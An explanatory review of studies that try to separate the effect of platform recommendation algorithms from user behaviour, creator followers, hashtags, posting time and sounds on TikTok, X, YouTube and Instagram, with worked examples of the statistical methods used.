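During the week of the campaign, the platform recommended 7.3% more game videos to the boosted group than to the control group, and the boosted users played 10.0% more game videos. The share of recommended game videos that they played was therefore 2.5% higher (1.100 / 1.073 = 1.025). About three quarters of the extra plays came from the feed offering more games, which play counts alone would not show.

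Even the 2.5% may not be due entirely to viewers, because Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. Part of their evidence that it learned from the clips is that its changes to the feed favoured categories related to celebrity content, whereas users' readiness to play what they were offered rose in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. If the clips had worked mainly as advertisements for celebrities, that readiness should have risen most in the related categories.

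### What the TikTok null result shows

Bandy and Diakopoulos found no significant difference in plays between the Tulsa protest videos and other videos once they held likes, comments and shares constant. In effect, they compared reactions per play, which were roughly the same for Tulsa videos as for other videos with similar numbers of likes, comments and shares.

This is evidence against one kind of favouritism, in which a platform pushes videos on people who don't care for them. Suppose 10% of viewers like an ordinary video, and the platform doubles a topic video's plays from 1,000 to 2,000 by showing it to extra people, only 5% of whom like it. The video then has 150 likes. An ordinary video with 150 likes has 1,500 plays, so a modeller who holds likes constant finds that the topic raises plays by a third, which is less than the true doubling but still noticeable. If the extra viewers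 like the video as readily as everyone else does, the modeller finds no effect.

TikTok may have boosted the Tulsa videos despite the null result. The videos gained plays, and they also averaged 2,274 more likes than the same users' median videos. Either an enthusiastic audience or a boost would raise both numbers. Bandy and Diakopoulos also noticed videos that urged viewers to like, comment or share "for the algorithm". Plays gained that way depended on both the viewers' deliberate engagement and the algorithm's response to it.

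The paper's abstract suggests that engagement explains the extra plays, but its methods section acknowledges that the algorithm's effect is "impossible to fully isolate given the available data".

Corsi's comparison of tweets has the same problem. The low-credibility tweets on climate change got nearly twice the impressions for similar engagement, so readers reacted to them about half as often per impression. It's impossible to tell from the totals whether Twitter pushed those tweets on uninterested readers or people were reluctant to share links to dubious sites.

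Likes can also be compared with visibility to look for signs of manipulation. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025) used new accounts to search TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for sensitive Chinese topics, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and compared the videos that appeared. On TikTok, the ratio of videos favourable to the Chinese Communist Party to critical ones was disproportionately high, although users liked and commented on the critical ones significantly more. The researchers reason that platforms normally amplify what people engage with, so they interpret the mismatch as a sign of manipulation.

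The mismatch is a good reason for suspicion, since suppression would normally reduce a video's likes. But it isn't proof, because a search can only return videos that exist, and the likes on each video don't show how many of each kind people had posted.

### Changing X's scoring rule in a simulation

Li and Gao avoid having to choose controls by rebuilding part of X's ranking system and changing it. They separate X's forecasts of how likely people are to reply to or like a post from its decision about how much each response counts. In 2023, for example, X made a reply worth 27 times as much as a like. If researchers hold the forecasts constant and change only how the platform combines them, any change in a post's exposure comes from the platform's choice.

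Li and Gao wanted to know whether this choice helps posts that link to unreliable websites. Their neural network has the same design as X's 2023 ranker but is much smaller. It uses 18 facts about the account, the tweet and the time of posting to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes (reposts with a comment added). They combined the predictions into a score using X's published weights, and chose a weight of 2 for quotes, which had no published weight. In their simulation, a tweet's score determines how many times it is shown, and a random process then determines how many reactions it gets.

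They calibrated the simulation on 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, collected from May to November of that year. They adjusted three parameters until the simulated tweets matched the real ones in the share that got no replies, and in the average and spread of reply counts among the rest. In the calibrated simulation, a tweet with a median score gets about 101 showings. To label credibility, they checked links against a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream news outlets. The two lists covered 2.2% of the posts.

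Li and Gao tested the simulation by comparing its showings of 18,884 labelled tweets with the impressions X had recorded for them. On average, low-credibility tweets got 33% as many impressions as high-credibility ones on X, and 37% as many showings in the simulation. The researchers claim only that this gap is smaller under X's formula than it would be under a different formula.

Li and Gao's explanation is the mix of reactions a tweet gets. They regard replies and quotes as thoughtful responses because they take effort, and likes and retweets as instant reactions. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes (leaving out likes) that a low-credibility tweet received, compared with 46.4% for a high-credibility tweet. X scores a tweet by adding up weighted predictions of each reaction, so a tweet that should get many likes and retweets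 can score well even if hardly anyone is likely to reply.

Changing the weights mostly failed to shift exposure away from the low-credibility tweets. Of the 2,083 combinations Li and Gao tried, 74.3% shifted exposure towards them. A different kind of rule did shift exposure away from these tweets, and counting only replies and quotes achieved just 6.9% of that shift. The best combination achieved 74.6% of it, but ranked tweets by predicted quotes alone, which no platform is likely to do. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

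The rule that worked best in the simulation multiplies the whole score by a number g between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ) / s))

T is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold the platform sets, and s controls how sharply g changes around the threshold. g is 0.5 when T equals θ.

Here is an invented example with θ = 1 and s = 0.5, the settings in Li and Gao's main test. Tweet C's predictions are 0.05 for a reply, 0.8 for a retweet and 0.9 for a like. With the 2023 weights, it scores 0.675 + 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.925. Tweet D's predictions, in the same order, are 0.12, 0.1 and 0.3. It scores 1.62 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.87, so C ranks just above D. Under the threshold rule, g is 0.34 for C and 0.78 for D, which lowers their scores to 0.66 and 1.45 and puts D far above C.

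In the simulation, the rule cut the scores of 63.4% of low-credibility tweets by more than half, compared with 47.3% of high-credibility tweets. The average low-credibility tweet lost about 38 showings relative to high-credibility tweets, but that figure exaggerates the effect because the rule also changed the total number of showings. With the total fixed, the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure fell by 5%, or by 8% with a stricter threshold of 2. Based on the published figures, their starting share was about 44%, so the stricter threshold would reduce it to about 40%.

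Li and Gao repeated the analysis in 46 variations. They retrained the network with different random starting points and up to five times as much data, tried other types of network, used posts from another week, and changed which reactions counted as thoughtful. The threshold rule and two similar rules shifted exposure away from low-credibility tweets every time, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular setting.

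But the variations all share the simulation's basic assumptions. For instance, results were identical with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 simulated users because the users don't affect the outcome. A tweet's score determines at the start how many times it is shown, and reactions don't earn it more showings. The simulation therefore leaves out the engagement loop, which is what makes holding likes constant so contentious. On a real platform, the rule's effect might grow as early differences in exposure widened, or shrink as authors learned to provoke replies.

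The rebuilt ranker also has no information about the viewer, whereas X's ranker predicts how one particular person will react. Li and Gao acknowledge that they trained their reconstruction on far less data than X has, and that they didn't retrain it after changing the rule, so they measured only the immediate effect. They suggest a field test with a cooperating platform.

The threshold rule doesn't detect falsehood either. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the rule didn't demote the misleading ones any more than the others. Tweets with Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks, relied less on instant reactions than similar tweets without notes, so the rule would demote them slightly less.

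Forecasting and judgement are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. The network learned from tweets that X's ranking had already distributed. If X had shown low-credibility tweets mainly to people who retweet a lot and seldom reply, the network would have learned that such tweets draw few replies, and part of the 13-point difference in reply shares would come from X's earlier choices about who saw them. A network trained on random showings, like those from Kuaishou, would not have this problem.

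## What followers, posting time, sounds, hashtags and mentions contribute

Authors choose a post's hashtags, sound, mentions and posting time before anyone sees it. The post's success can cause likes but can't cause these choices, so the problem with holding likes constant doesn't arise here. The main difficulty is that authors don't choose these features at random. People who use trending sounds may also edit better or post more often, and a large following is the result of earlier posts that did well. An estimate's reliability depends mostly on how the study accounted for differences between authors.

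### Followers: two TikTok studies that seem to disagree

Bandy and Diakopoulos found a rank correlation of only 0.48 between a TikTok video's play count and its author's follower count. Ling and colleagues found that having at least 10,000 followers was the strongest sign that a video would go viral. These results are much more compatible than they seem.

Ling and colleagues sampled only the most and least liked videos under each hashtag, which makes any predictor look stronger than it would across all videos. If followers and likes both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a correlation of about 0.34 across all videos would be enough for 90% of the viral videos' creators to have at least 10,000 followers, compared with 24% of the others. This assumption is crude, but it implies that the "strongest predictor" is no stronger than the "moderate" one.

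The two studies also compared follower count with different predictors. Bandy and Diakopoulos included likes, comments and shares, which rise almost automatically with plays. Ling and colleagues included no reaction counts, only features such as camera distance and on-screen text. They measured success in likes, which followers probably give more readily than strangers do.

The studies also compared different things. Ling and colleagues mostly compared videos by different creators, while Bandy and Diakopoulos had about 130 videos for each user. A follower count can't explain why one of a user's videos gets 200 plays and another gets 20,000.

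Neither correlation shows how much followers contribute to a video's success, because a viral video also brings in new followers. A follower count recorded afterwards may partly be a result of that success.

### TikTok compared with YouTube

Much of the evidence that followers matter less on TikTok than elsewhere comes from *Fifteen Seconds of Fame* (Guinaudeau, Munger and Votta, 2022). The researchers used hashtags such as #MAGA and #democrats to find 865 political accounts, then looked at the accounts that had interacted with their videos. They coded nearly 2,000 accounts by hand and trained software to recognise more, which gave them 11,546 accounts and 1,998,642 videos to compare with the top 33 political channels on YouTube. A TikTok account's views depended less on its number of followers than a YouTube channel's views did on its number of subscribers.

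According to Penn State's *TikTok lowers barriers to virality, keeps tight control through algorithm*, a TikTok account's most popular video had 64 times as many views as its typical video, compared with 40 times on YouTube. Munger attributes the difference to the more central role of TikTok's algorithm.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between thousands of accounts of all sizes and 33 of YouTube's most successful channels, which probably have unusually loyal audiences. An account that posts more often also has more chances of one enormous hit, however the platform ranks videos. The ratio does show that follower counts can't explain most of the variation within an account, since they change little from one video to the next. Content, luck and the algorithm could all contribute to that variation.

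The platforms differ less in views per follower. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) reports that leading science communicators averaged 0.25 views per follower on TikTok and 0.21 per subscriber on YouTube. This is consistent with the finding about political accounts, because two platforms can have the same average ratio even if views rise steeply with followers on one and hardly at all on the other.

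Newer work has focused on how few accounts get most of the attention. Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025), in *Political supply on TikTok*, collected 3.6 billion American posts from October 2024 to October 2025. They found posts by trying possible video ID numbers, which avoids the biases of TikTok's search engine, and reached about 85% coverage. Politics made up 1% of posts and 3% of consumption, and a small group of producers received an extreme share of the attention.

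The researchers conclude that followers reflect attention but don't drive it. Billions of posts are a good basis for saying that followers reflect attention, but a descriptive dataset of any size can't establish the causal claim that they don't drive it. The researchers themselves say that describing what happens has to come before explaining why.

It also matters whether views are concentrated in a few videos or in a few accounts. In viral.app's *Short-Form Videos in German Politics 2025*, a vendor's analysis of 32,443 TikTok and Instagram videos by members of the Bundestag, the top 1% of videos got 49.3% of all views and the top ten accounts got 42.0%. Chance alone could produce the first figure, with a different politician getting lucky each week. The second suggests that some accounts have a lasting advantage, though that advantage could come from fame or skill as easily as from followers.

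### What a larger following adds to one video

The best causal estimate of how followers affect views comes from *Mega or Micro?* (Tian, Dew and Iyengar, 2023). The study covered just over half a million videos under 216 hashtags that appeared on TikTok's Discover page between October 2020 and April 2021. It measured the creator's followers on the day each video was posted and the video's views two weeks later, so the video's own success could not inflate the follower count.

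A video's subject, such as cats, may also attract both followers and views, and so may promoting the video on Instagram. To account for content, the researchers trained a neural network to compress each video's images, sound, text and editing into a list of numbers, and held those numbers constant. To account for promotion, they used an instrumental variable, which affects the supposed cause but can influence the outcome only through that cause.

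The study used another creator's past likes as an instrument for follower count. For a video of avocado toast, for example, the researchers found the second most similar video under the same hashtag and counted the likes its creator had received on earlier videos. Public interest in healthy food should raise both those likes and the first creator's followers. But once content is held constant, one person's old likes shouldn't bring views to another person's new video. The researchers then estimated how views changed with the part of the follower count that the instrument predicted.

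The result was an average elasticity of 0.10, which means that 1% more followers brought 0.10% more views. For a larger change in followers,

views after / views before = (followers after / followers before)^0.10

so doubling a following raises views by about 7%, and multiplying it by ten raises them by about 26%. The elasticity was highest at about 6,500 followers. It was also lower for hashtags that encouraged people to interact, at 0.08, than for informative or entertaining ones, at around 0.15.

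Raw counts give a very different impression. In a presentation of the study, Tian and colleagues showed four creators:

| Followers | Impressions |
|---|---|
| 79,000 | 26,000 |
| 1.5 million | 850,000 |
| 8.6 million | 455,000 |
| 16.7 million | 1.3 million |

The last creator has 211 times as many followers as the first and 50 times as many impressions. At an elasticity of 0.10, the extra followers would account for only a 1.7-fold difference in impressions.

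This estimate supports a causal claim better than any correlation does, but it depends on the neural network having captured the content. In a test of reconstructing a video's words from the numbers representing it, the network got 38% right, compared with 4% for a simple guess. If it missed part of what makes a subject popular, that popularity would raise both the neighbour's old likes and the new video's views, and the method would attribute the extra views to followers. The true elasticity would then probably be even lower. The sample is also unusual because its videos averaged more than a million views.

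### Comparing a creator's posts with each other

For features that change from post to post, researchers can limit comparisons to posts by the same creator. In a hypothetical example of why this matters, two creators each publish ten posts, some with a popular hashtag.

| | Without the hashtag | With the hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Large creator | 8 posts, 10,000 views each | 2 posts, 11,000 views each |
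| Small creator | 2 posts, 1,000 views each | 8 posts, 1,100 views each |
| Average of all posts | 8,200 views | 3,080 views |

Both creators get 10% more views when they use the hashtag. Posts with the hashtag still get 62% fewer views on average, because the small creator uses it more.

Statisticians call the remedy fixed effects. It takes three steps:

1. Convert views to logarithms and subtract each creator's own average.
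2. Do the same for the hashtag, counted as 1 if present and 0 if not. The large creator's average is 0.2, so a post with the hashtag becomes +0.8 and one without it −0.2.
3. Fit one line through all the remaining differences.

In this example, the slope is 0.095, which is the logarithm of 1.1, so the method recovers the 10% gain.

Subtracting each creator's average removes everything that stays the same about a creator, including fame, talent and most of the following, even if nobody measured it. Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, studied TikTok videos that present ordinary foods as dangerous. Viewers shared these videos 2.44 times as often per view as other food videos, but the ratio fell to 1.31 when the comparison was between videos by the same creator. The study had no follower counts, but the within-creator comparison doesn't need them. That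 comparison is narrow, though, because the sample included at most two videos per creator.

Paekivi and Karjus used a less strict version in their study of Estonian brands. Their model gave each account its own baseline but pulled the baselines towards the overall average, and adjusted for followers and video age. This makes better use of accounts with few videos, but lets some of the differences between accounts affect the estimates again.

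Creator fixed effects can't remove differences between one creator's posts. If creators add a trending hashtag only to the videos they are proudest of, the hashtag's estimated effect will include the effect of the videos' quality. The method also can't estimate the effect of follower count well, because the count hardly changes from one post to the next and changes partly because of how the posts did.

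### Double machine learning and the DIRECT framework

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *DIRECT*, combined machine learning with comparisons between posts by the same creator. They studied 232,088 sponsored beauty posts on Instagram by 1,527 creators in 2024 and 2025, an average of 152 posts each. CLIP, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a phrase, scored each picture on 11 scales, such as warm versus cool colours. The outcome measure was the logarithm of likes.

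The researchers split each score into the creator's average and the post's deviation from that average. They call the link between creators' averages and their likes "audience preference", because creators with different styles attract different audiences. The link between deviations and likes is the "creative effect", or what happens when a creator departs from their usual style. An ordinary regression across all posts mixes the two:

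pooled estimate = w_B × audience preference + w_W × creative effect

The weights w_B and w_W depend on how much style varies between creators and how much it varies within each creator's posts, which is unrelated to the question being asked.

A creator's warmer pictures may also be brighter, so the researchers needed to separate each scale from the others. They used double machine learning, so called because it trains two prediction models. For the creative effect of text laid over a picture, for instance, the procedure is roughly as follows:

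1. Express each post's text score as a deviation from its creator's average, set aside a fifth of the creators, and train both models on the rest.
2. The first model predicts a post's likes from everything except its text score, including the posting time, the faces in the picture, the creator's followers and the other ten scales.
3. The second model predicts the text score from the same information.
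4. For the creators set aside, subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves the part that the other features can't explain.
5. Repeat with each fifth in turn, then fit a line through all the leftovers. Its slope is the estimated effect.

Suppose the models predict that a post will be 0.1 above its creator's average for text and get 500 likes, but it is actually 0.6 above and gets 450. The post had 0.5 more text than expected and 10% fewer likes. One post can't establish a pattern, but the line fitted across thousands of posts shows whether those with more text than expected tend to get more or fewer likes than expected. Setting creators aside during training matters because a flexible model can memorise the posts it trains on, which would make its prediction errors artificially small.

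Four of the 11 scales show what the split can do. The figures are changes in the logarithm of likes per unit of each scale:

| Style | Audience preference | Creative effect | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin tone | +2.13 | −0.64 | +0.95 |
| Warmer colours | −3.90 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| More text on the picture | −9.04 | −2.68 | −5.39 |
| Closer framing | −2.71 | −0.47 | +0.09 |

Skin tone is the clearest case where the pooled estimate and the creative effect have opposite signs. The pooled estimate suggests about 5% more likes for each standard deviation towards lighter skin, but this is because creators whose pictures usually show lighter skin tend to have larger followings. When a given creator posted pictures with darker skin than usual, they got about 1.8% more likes per standard deviation. A brand relying on the pooled estimate might therefore mistakenly see a reason to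 feature lighter-skinned models. For text, both effects are negative, but the pooled estimate is about 15% and the creative effect about 7%.

Liu and colleagues list two scales on which the pooled estimate has the wrong sign, skin tone and framing. The framing example is weaker than it looks because its pooled estimate, +0.09, isn't significantly different from zero. That estimate came from fitting the pooled model separately, as the researchers acknowledge can happen. A weighted average of the two effects, −2.71 and −0.47, would be negative.

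Among creators not used to fit the estimates, posts that followed the creative-effect estimates got 11.47% more likes per standard deviation of the combined style score. Posts that followed the pooled estimates got 7.94% more, a 31% smaller gain. Using fixed effects alone, without machine learning, gave estimates that were 40–100% larger on most scales and had the opposite sign on two.

The effect of creative style is causal only if nothing else about a post changes along with its style, and sponsors' briefs may well change other things too. Liu and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would have to be roughly eight times as influential as their strongest control to explain away the skin-tone result. But the effects are small, as each style feature explains less than 1% of the variation in a creator's likes.

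More importantly for estimating the algorithm's share, DIRECT's outcome is likes, not impressions. A picture with less text may get more likes because viewers prefer it or because Instagram shows it to more people. DIRECT therefore separates the effect of creators from that of their creative choices, but not the effect of audience preferences from that of Instagram's ranking.

### Posting time

Klug and colleagues (2021) tested what TikTok users believe about the algorithm. Users thought that engagement, posting time and using many hashtags helped a video. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) reports that Klug and colleagues' data confirmed the first two. But they compared existing videos, so they can't rule out that experienced creators both choose better hours and make better videos.

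Estimates of how much posting time matters vary widely. In *When-To-Post on Social Networks* (2015), Spasojevic, Li and colleagues used more than a billion messages and reactions to recommend personalized posting times, and found gains in reactions of up to 17% on Facebook and 4% on Twitter. In *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* (2019), Kumar, Ande and colleagues found that the best of six schedules could bring up to seven times the average number of reactions on Facebook pages.

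The smaller figures are easier to believe because an analyst who picks the best of a week's 168 hours after seeing the results will usually pick one that was partly lucky. A few very popular posts can make an ordinary hour look excellent. Both studies also counted reactions, which are only an indirect measure of visibility.

Metricool (2026), which sells software for scheduling and analysing posts, advises posting around 8 p.m., when activity on TikTok peaks. More people are online then, but more creators may be posting too. In Metricool's figures, posts keep collecting views for days, so the posting hour probably has only a brief direct effect. If it matters a great deal, that must be because early reactions lead to later recommendations.

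A creator could test whether posting time affects their views by tossing a coin to choose between two times for each video. In *Fifteen Seconds of Fame*, which had about 173 videos per account, a peak of 64 times an account's typical views is roughly what chance would produce if the natural logarithm of its views had a standard deviation of 1.5. With that much variation, the creator would need about 2,900 videos, or nearly eight years of daily posting, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17% gain. A platform or scheduling company could run the test in a week by pooling thousands of accounts, but there seems to be no published randomised test of posting time from 2025 or 2026. DIRECT makes within-creator comparisons, but it holds posting time constant rather than testing its effect.

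### Hashtags

*A Comprehensive Review on Hashtag Recommendation* (2025) repeats the most quoted figure, that tweets with hashtags get about twice as much interaction as tweets without them. The figure compares tweets by different people on different subjects. Organisations and people tweeting about big events probably use hashtags more, and both would get more interaction even without them.

According to *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Klug and colleagues found that very popular hashtags such as #foryou did not make a TikTok video more likely to be recommended, contrary to the users' third belief. Users may add such tags to videos they fear will do badly, which would hide a small benefit but would be less likely to hide a large one.

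Vendors disagree about hashtags. In Metricool's data, posts with at least one hashtag got 5% more views than the average post, and the company recommends using one or two specific tags and avoiding #fyp and #viral. OpusClip's *The Anatomy of a Viral TikTok in 2026* gives nearly the opposite advice. Its most-viewed videos averaged 10.4 hashtags, and the bottom quarter averaged 4.8. Videos that mixed specific and generic tags had a median of 527,500 views, against 210,000 for those with only specific tags.

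OpusClip's comparison of tagging strategies uses 1,389 videos, not the 13.5 million clips mentioned in its title, and it doesn't compare different strategies used by the same creator. The difference could be due entirely to which creators use each strategy, as in the example of the large and small creators.

Metricool's 5% has a different problem, because it is measured against an average that includes the posts with hashtags. If half of all posts have a hashtag, those without one must be 5% below average, so posts with hashtags get 11% more views than posts without. If 80% have one, those without must be 20% below average, and the gap is 31%. The 5% could therefore reflect a small association or a fairly large one, and neither would show that hashtags increase views.

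Generic hashtags probably do little for a video's visibility on TikTok, and nobody has published a convincing estimate for specific ones. A study comparing videos by the same creator would be easy to do with public data, but it would still have to separate the effect of the hashtag from that of the subject, since a creator who adds #chess to a video has usually made a video about chess.

### Sounds and mentions

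The evidence on sounds is thin. Metricool describes a sound as a signal that gives the algorithm context, but doesn't estimate how much it helps. Tian and colleagues included the soundtrack in their numerical summary of each video, but only to hold it constant. When Ye and colleagues dropped the group of features that included music from their forecasting model, its error barely rose. This suggests a sound adds little to a forecast that already uses the other features. It doesn't show that changing a video's sound would have no effect, because the other features may carry the same information.

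Causal evidence would require something like a creator posting matched videos with randomly chosen sounds. Without that, the effect of a trending sound is especially hard to separate from the effect of the trend itself. People adopt a sound because videos with it are already doing well, often as part of a joke or dance that is popular in its own right.

There is even less evidence on mentions, as none of the studies described here estimates what a mention adds. A video that mentions a singer is usually about that singer, whose fans might have watched it without the mention. The contribution of mentions will be unknown until a study varies them independently of the subject.

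### Where the views come from, and why a route is not a cause

Creators can see figures that outsiders can't, including the routes by which viewers reached each video. Metricool pooled such data for 2.31 million posts by more than 92,000 of its customers' accounts, covering January and February of 2025 and 2026. The trade publication Net Influencer gives the shares of TikTok views for early 2026:

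| Route | Share of views |
|---|---|
| For You feed | 73% |
| Author's profile | 11% |
| Hashtags | 10% |
| Search | 4% |
| Following feed | 2% |

Sounds contributed less than 1% of direct traffic. The accounts measured belong to people who use software to manage their posts, and they are far from typical, averaging 32,895 views per post. However, the For You feed's share hadn't changed in a year, and it is similar to the more than two thirds of their time that Penn State reported users spend on that feed.

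The table records the last step a viewer took, and a hashtag or a follower can influence the steps before it, so the 73% for the algorithm and 2% for followers are not shares of credit. Suppose a video gets 10,000 views, 1,000 of them from people browsing a hashtag, and each view leads on average to half a further view through recommendation. The 1,000 hashtag views then lead to another 1,000 in For You, so without the hashtag the video would lose about 2,000 views. If the hashtag also helped TikTok find the right audience, the loss would be larger. But some of the people browsing the hashtag would have come across the video in For You anyway, which makes the loss smaller.

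The 2% for the following feed is even less informative about followers, because a follower who sees a new video in the For You feed counts towards the 73%. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) cites tests with automated accounts in which following someone affected the For You feed more than language, location, likes or viewing time did.

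Tian and colleagues' elasticity of 0.10 gives a rough check on how much the table leaves out. It implies that a creator with a tenth of the followers would get about 21% fewer views. The following feed and the profile together supply only 13% of views, and some profile visitors are strangers. Even if the smaller creator lost all of those views, at least 8 percentage points of the drop would have to come from other routes, most likely because fewer followers would give the video the early views and likes that lead TikTok to recommend it more widely. The two figures come from different years and very different samples, so the gap is only a rough indication.

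## Whether outsiders can hold user behaviour constant

Followers, hashtags and sounds affect a video's visibility partly through how viewers react to it, and viewers can react only to what the platform shows them. A platform can separate its algorithm's effect from viewers' behaviour by giving randomly chosen users a different feed. Outsiders usually can't, so they either run test accounts that follow set rules or ask real people to donate records of what they saw and did. Researchers know exactly how a test account behaved, but no real person behaves quite like that. Donated records contain real behaviour, which researchers can't repeat with a different feed.

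### Bots that copy a real YouTube viewer

Suppose someone watches a lot of far-right videos on YouTube. Browsing records show what the person watched, but not which recommendations they ignored. A test account that clicks on every recommendation shows where the recommendations lead, but not where the person would have gone anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two by having software copy a real viewer and then stop copying. The experiment had five steps:

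1. The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. They used only people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and cut their histories into stretches of 120 consecutive videos.
2. They chose 125 stretches, 32 of them almost entirely centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have contained very few.
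3. For each stretch, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the same first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same evidence about the tastes of all four.
4. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. Another always played the top video in the sidebar. The other two picked at random, one from the top 30 videos in the sidebar and the other from the top 15 on the homepage.
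5. The researchers gave each video a score for partisanship, based on its channel, and compared the four bots.

YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations, so they ran the experiment two or three times for most stretches, which produced 1,304 bot histories. They then calculated

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

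The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that the person's own choices were more partisan than the videos the recommendations led to. In a regression that accounted for viewing history, the starting gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. These gaps are modest, since partisanship scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. But they widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so thirty such videos would add roughly one standard deviation. For centrist viewers, the four bots ended up with videos of similar partisanship.

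Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that YouTube's recommender, if anything, moderates them. They got similar results for far-left viewers, and when the bots subscribed to the person's favourite channels. When they measured popularity instead of partisanship, using a score based on views, likes and comments, they found no consistent effect of the recommender.

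A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar didn't.

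Calling the gap "preference" is generous, because the person whose history the control bot copied was using YouTube with its recommendations switched on. If a homepage shows 15 videos, three of them far-right, and the person always clicks on one of those three, everything they watch is far-right, compared with a fifth of what a bot picking at random watches. The method counts the whole difference as preference, which is fair in that the person chose the videos. But they might never have found those videos without the homepage, and a far-right channel could get most of its audience from YouTube's recommender. The experiment compares normal use with always following the recommender, so it can't show what people would watch without one.

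### Test accounts with an interest on TikTok

TikTok's For You feed plays one video after another, so users mostly watch, skip or react to videos rather than pick them from a list. Researchers can therefore simulate an interest by controlling how a test account responds to each video. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), published in EPJ Data Science, reports an audit of this kind. The preprint, by Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), gives the details.

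Between June and August 2024 the researchers ran 42 bots with American locations, each set up to favour gaming, food or both. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify whether each video matched the bot's interest, based on the video's description and hashtags. If it matched, the bot liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. If not, the bot moved on after 5–10% of the video. Most bots watched about 3,000 videos over a week.

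Gaming videos eventually made up 67.4% of what the gaming bots saw, and food videos 52.3% of what the food bots saw. For bots with both interests, the two subjects together made up 67.2%. The change was usually sudden. A statistical test for abrupt shifts detected it after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food.

Baumann and colleagues expressed this as amplification over two baselines. One was the share of matching videos a bot saw before the sudden change, and the other was the share seen by bots with a different interest. For example, four of the gaming bots saw between 2.5% and 3.6% food videos, so by the second baseline TikTok showed the food bots roughly 15 to 20 times as much food content.

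Neither baseline is neutral. The gaming bots skipped food videos, which probably led TikTok to show them even fewer, and this would exaggerate the amplification. The other baseline, the food bots' early phase, is too short to be precise. If 3% of a food bot's first 140 videos were about food, that would be about four videos, and one more or fewer would change the baseline by about a quarter. The researchers wanted to run bots with no interests, but TikTok detected and removed them.

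They measured variety by dividing the number of different hashtags a bot saw by the total number. One gaming bot, for example, saw 14,634 hashtags, of which 4,388 were different, a ratio of 0.30. Bots that got more matching videos saw less variety, with correlations of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. Part of this is nearly automatic, because gaming videos tend to share hashtags. The ratio also falls as a bot watches more videos, and the bots didn't all watch the same number. Even for the gaming bots, about a third of the videos had nothing to do with gaming.

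As the share of matching videos in a bot's feed rose, the average number of likes on the videos it was shown fell. TikTok was showing the bot videos with modest like counts because they suited it, so a creator can gain visibility on a niche subject without a hit.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used test accounts to look for political bias. For 27 weeks before the election, they created 21 accounts a week on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, but a few in Georgia skipped this stage. All then watched up to 1,200 videos in the For You feed. Language models classified the political videos from their transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations.

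Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than the Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats. They got anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts got anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%.

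Since the accounts all followed comparable routines, the users' own choices can't easily explain the difference, but TikTok may have had more anti-Democratic videos, or more appealing ones. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public metrics such as likes, plays and follower counts, and the actual skew was well above what those models predicted. The models left out anything TikTok measures but doesn't publish, such as how long people watch. The training videos also differed, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers partly by the type of creator they watch, the two sets of accounts differed in more than party. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the cause was the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos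 or something else.

### Agents with fixed personas on X

A bot that likes every gaming video is a crude imitation of a person. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simple rule with a language model playing a character. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, and gave each persona to 80 accounts on X. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, GPT-4o read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half on For You and half on Following, and saw more than 200,000 posts.

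The researchers calculated each kind of post's average share of each account's Following and For You feeds, averaged those shares over the accounts, and expressed the change from Following to For You as a percentage. This gives every account the same weight, however many posts its feeds contained. An asterisk marks figures that are compatible with no effect.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
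|---|---|---|---|---|
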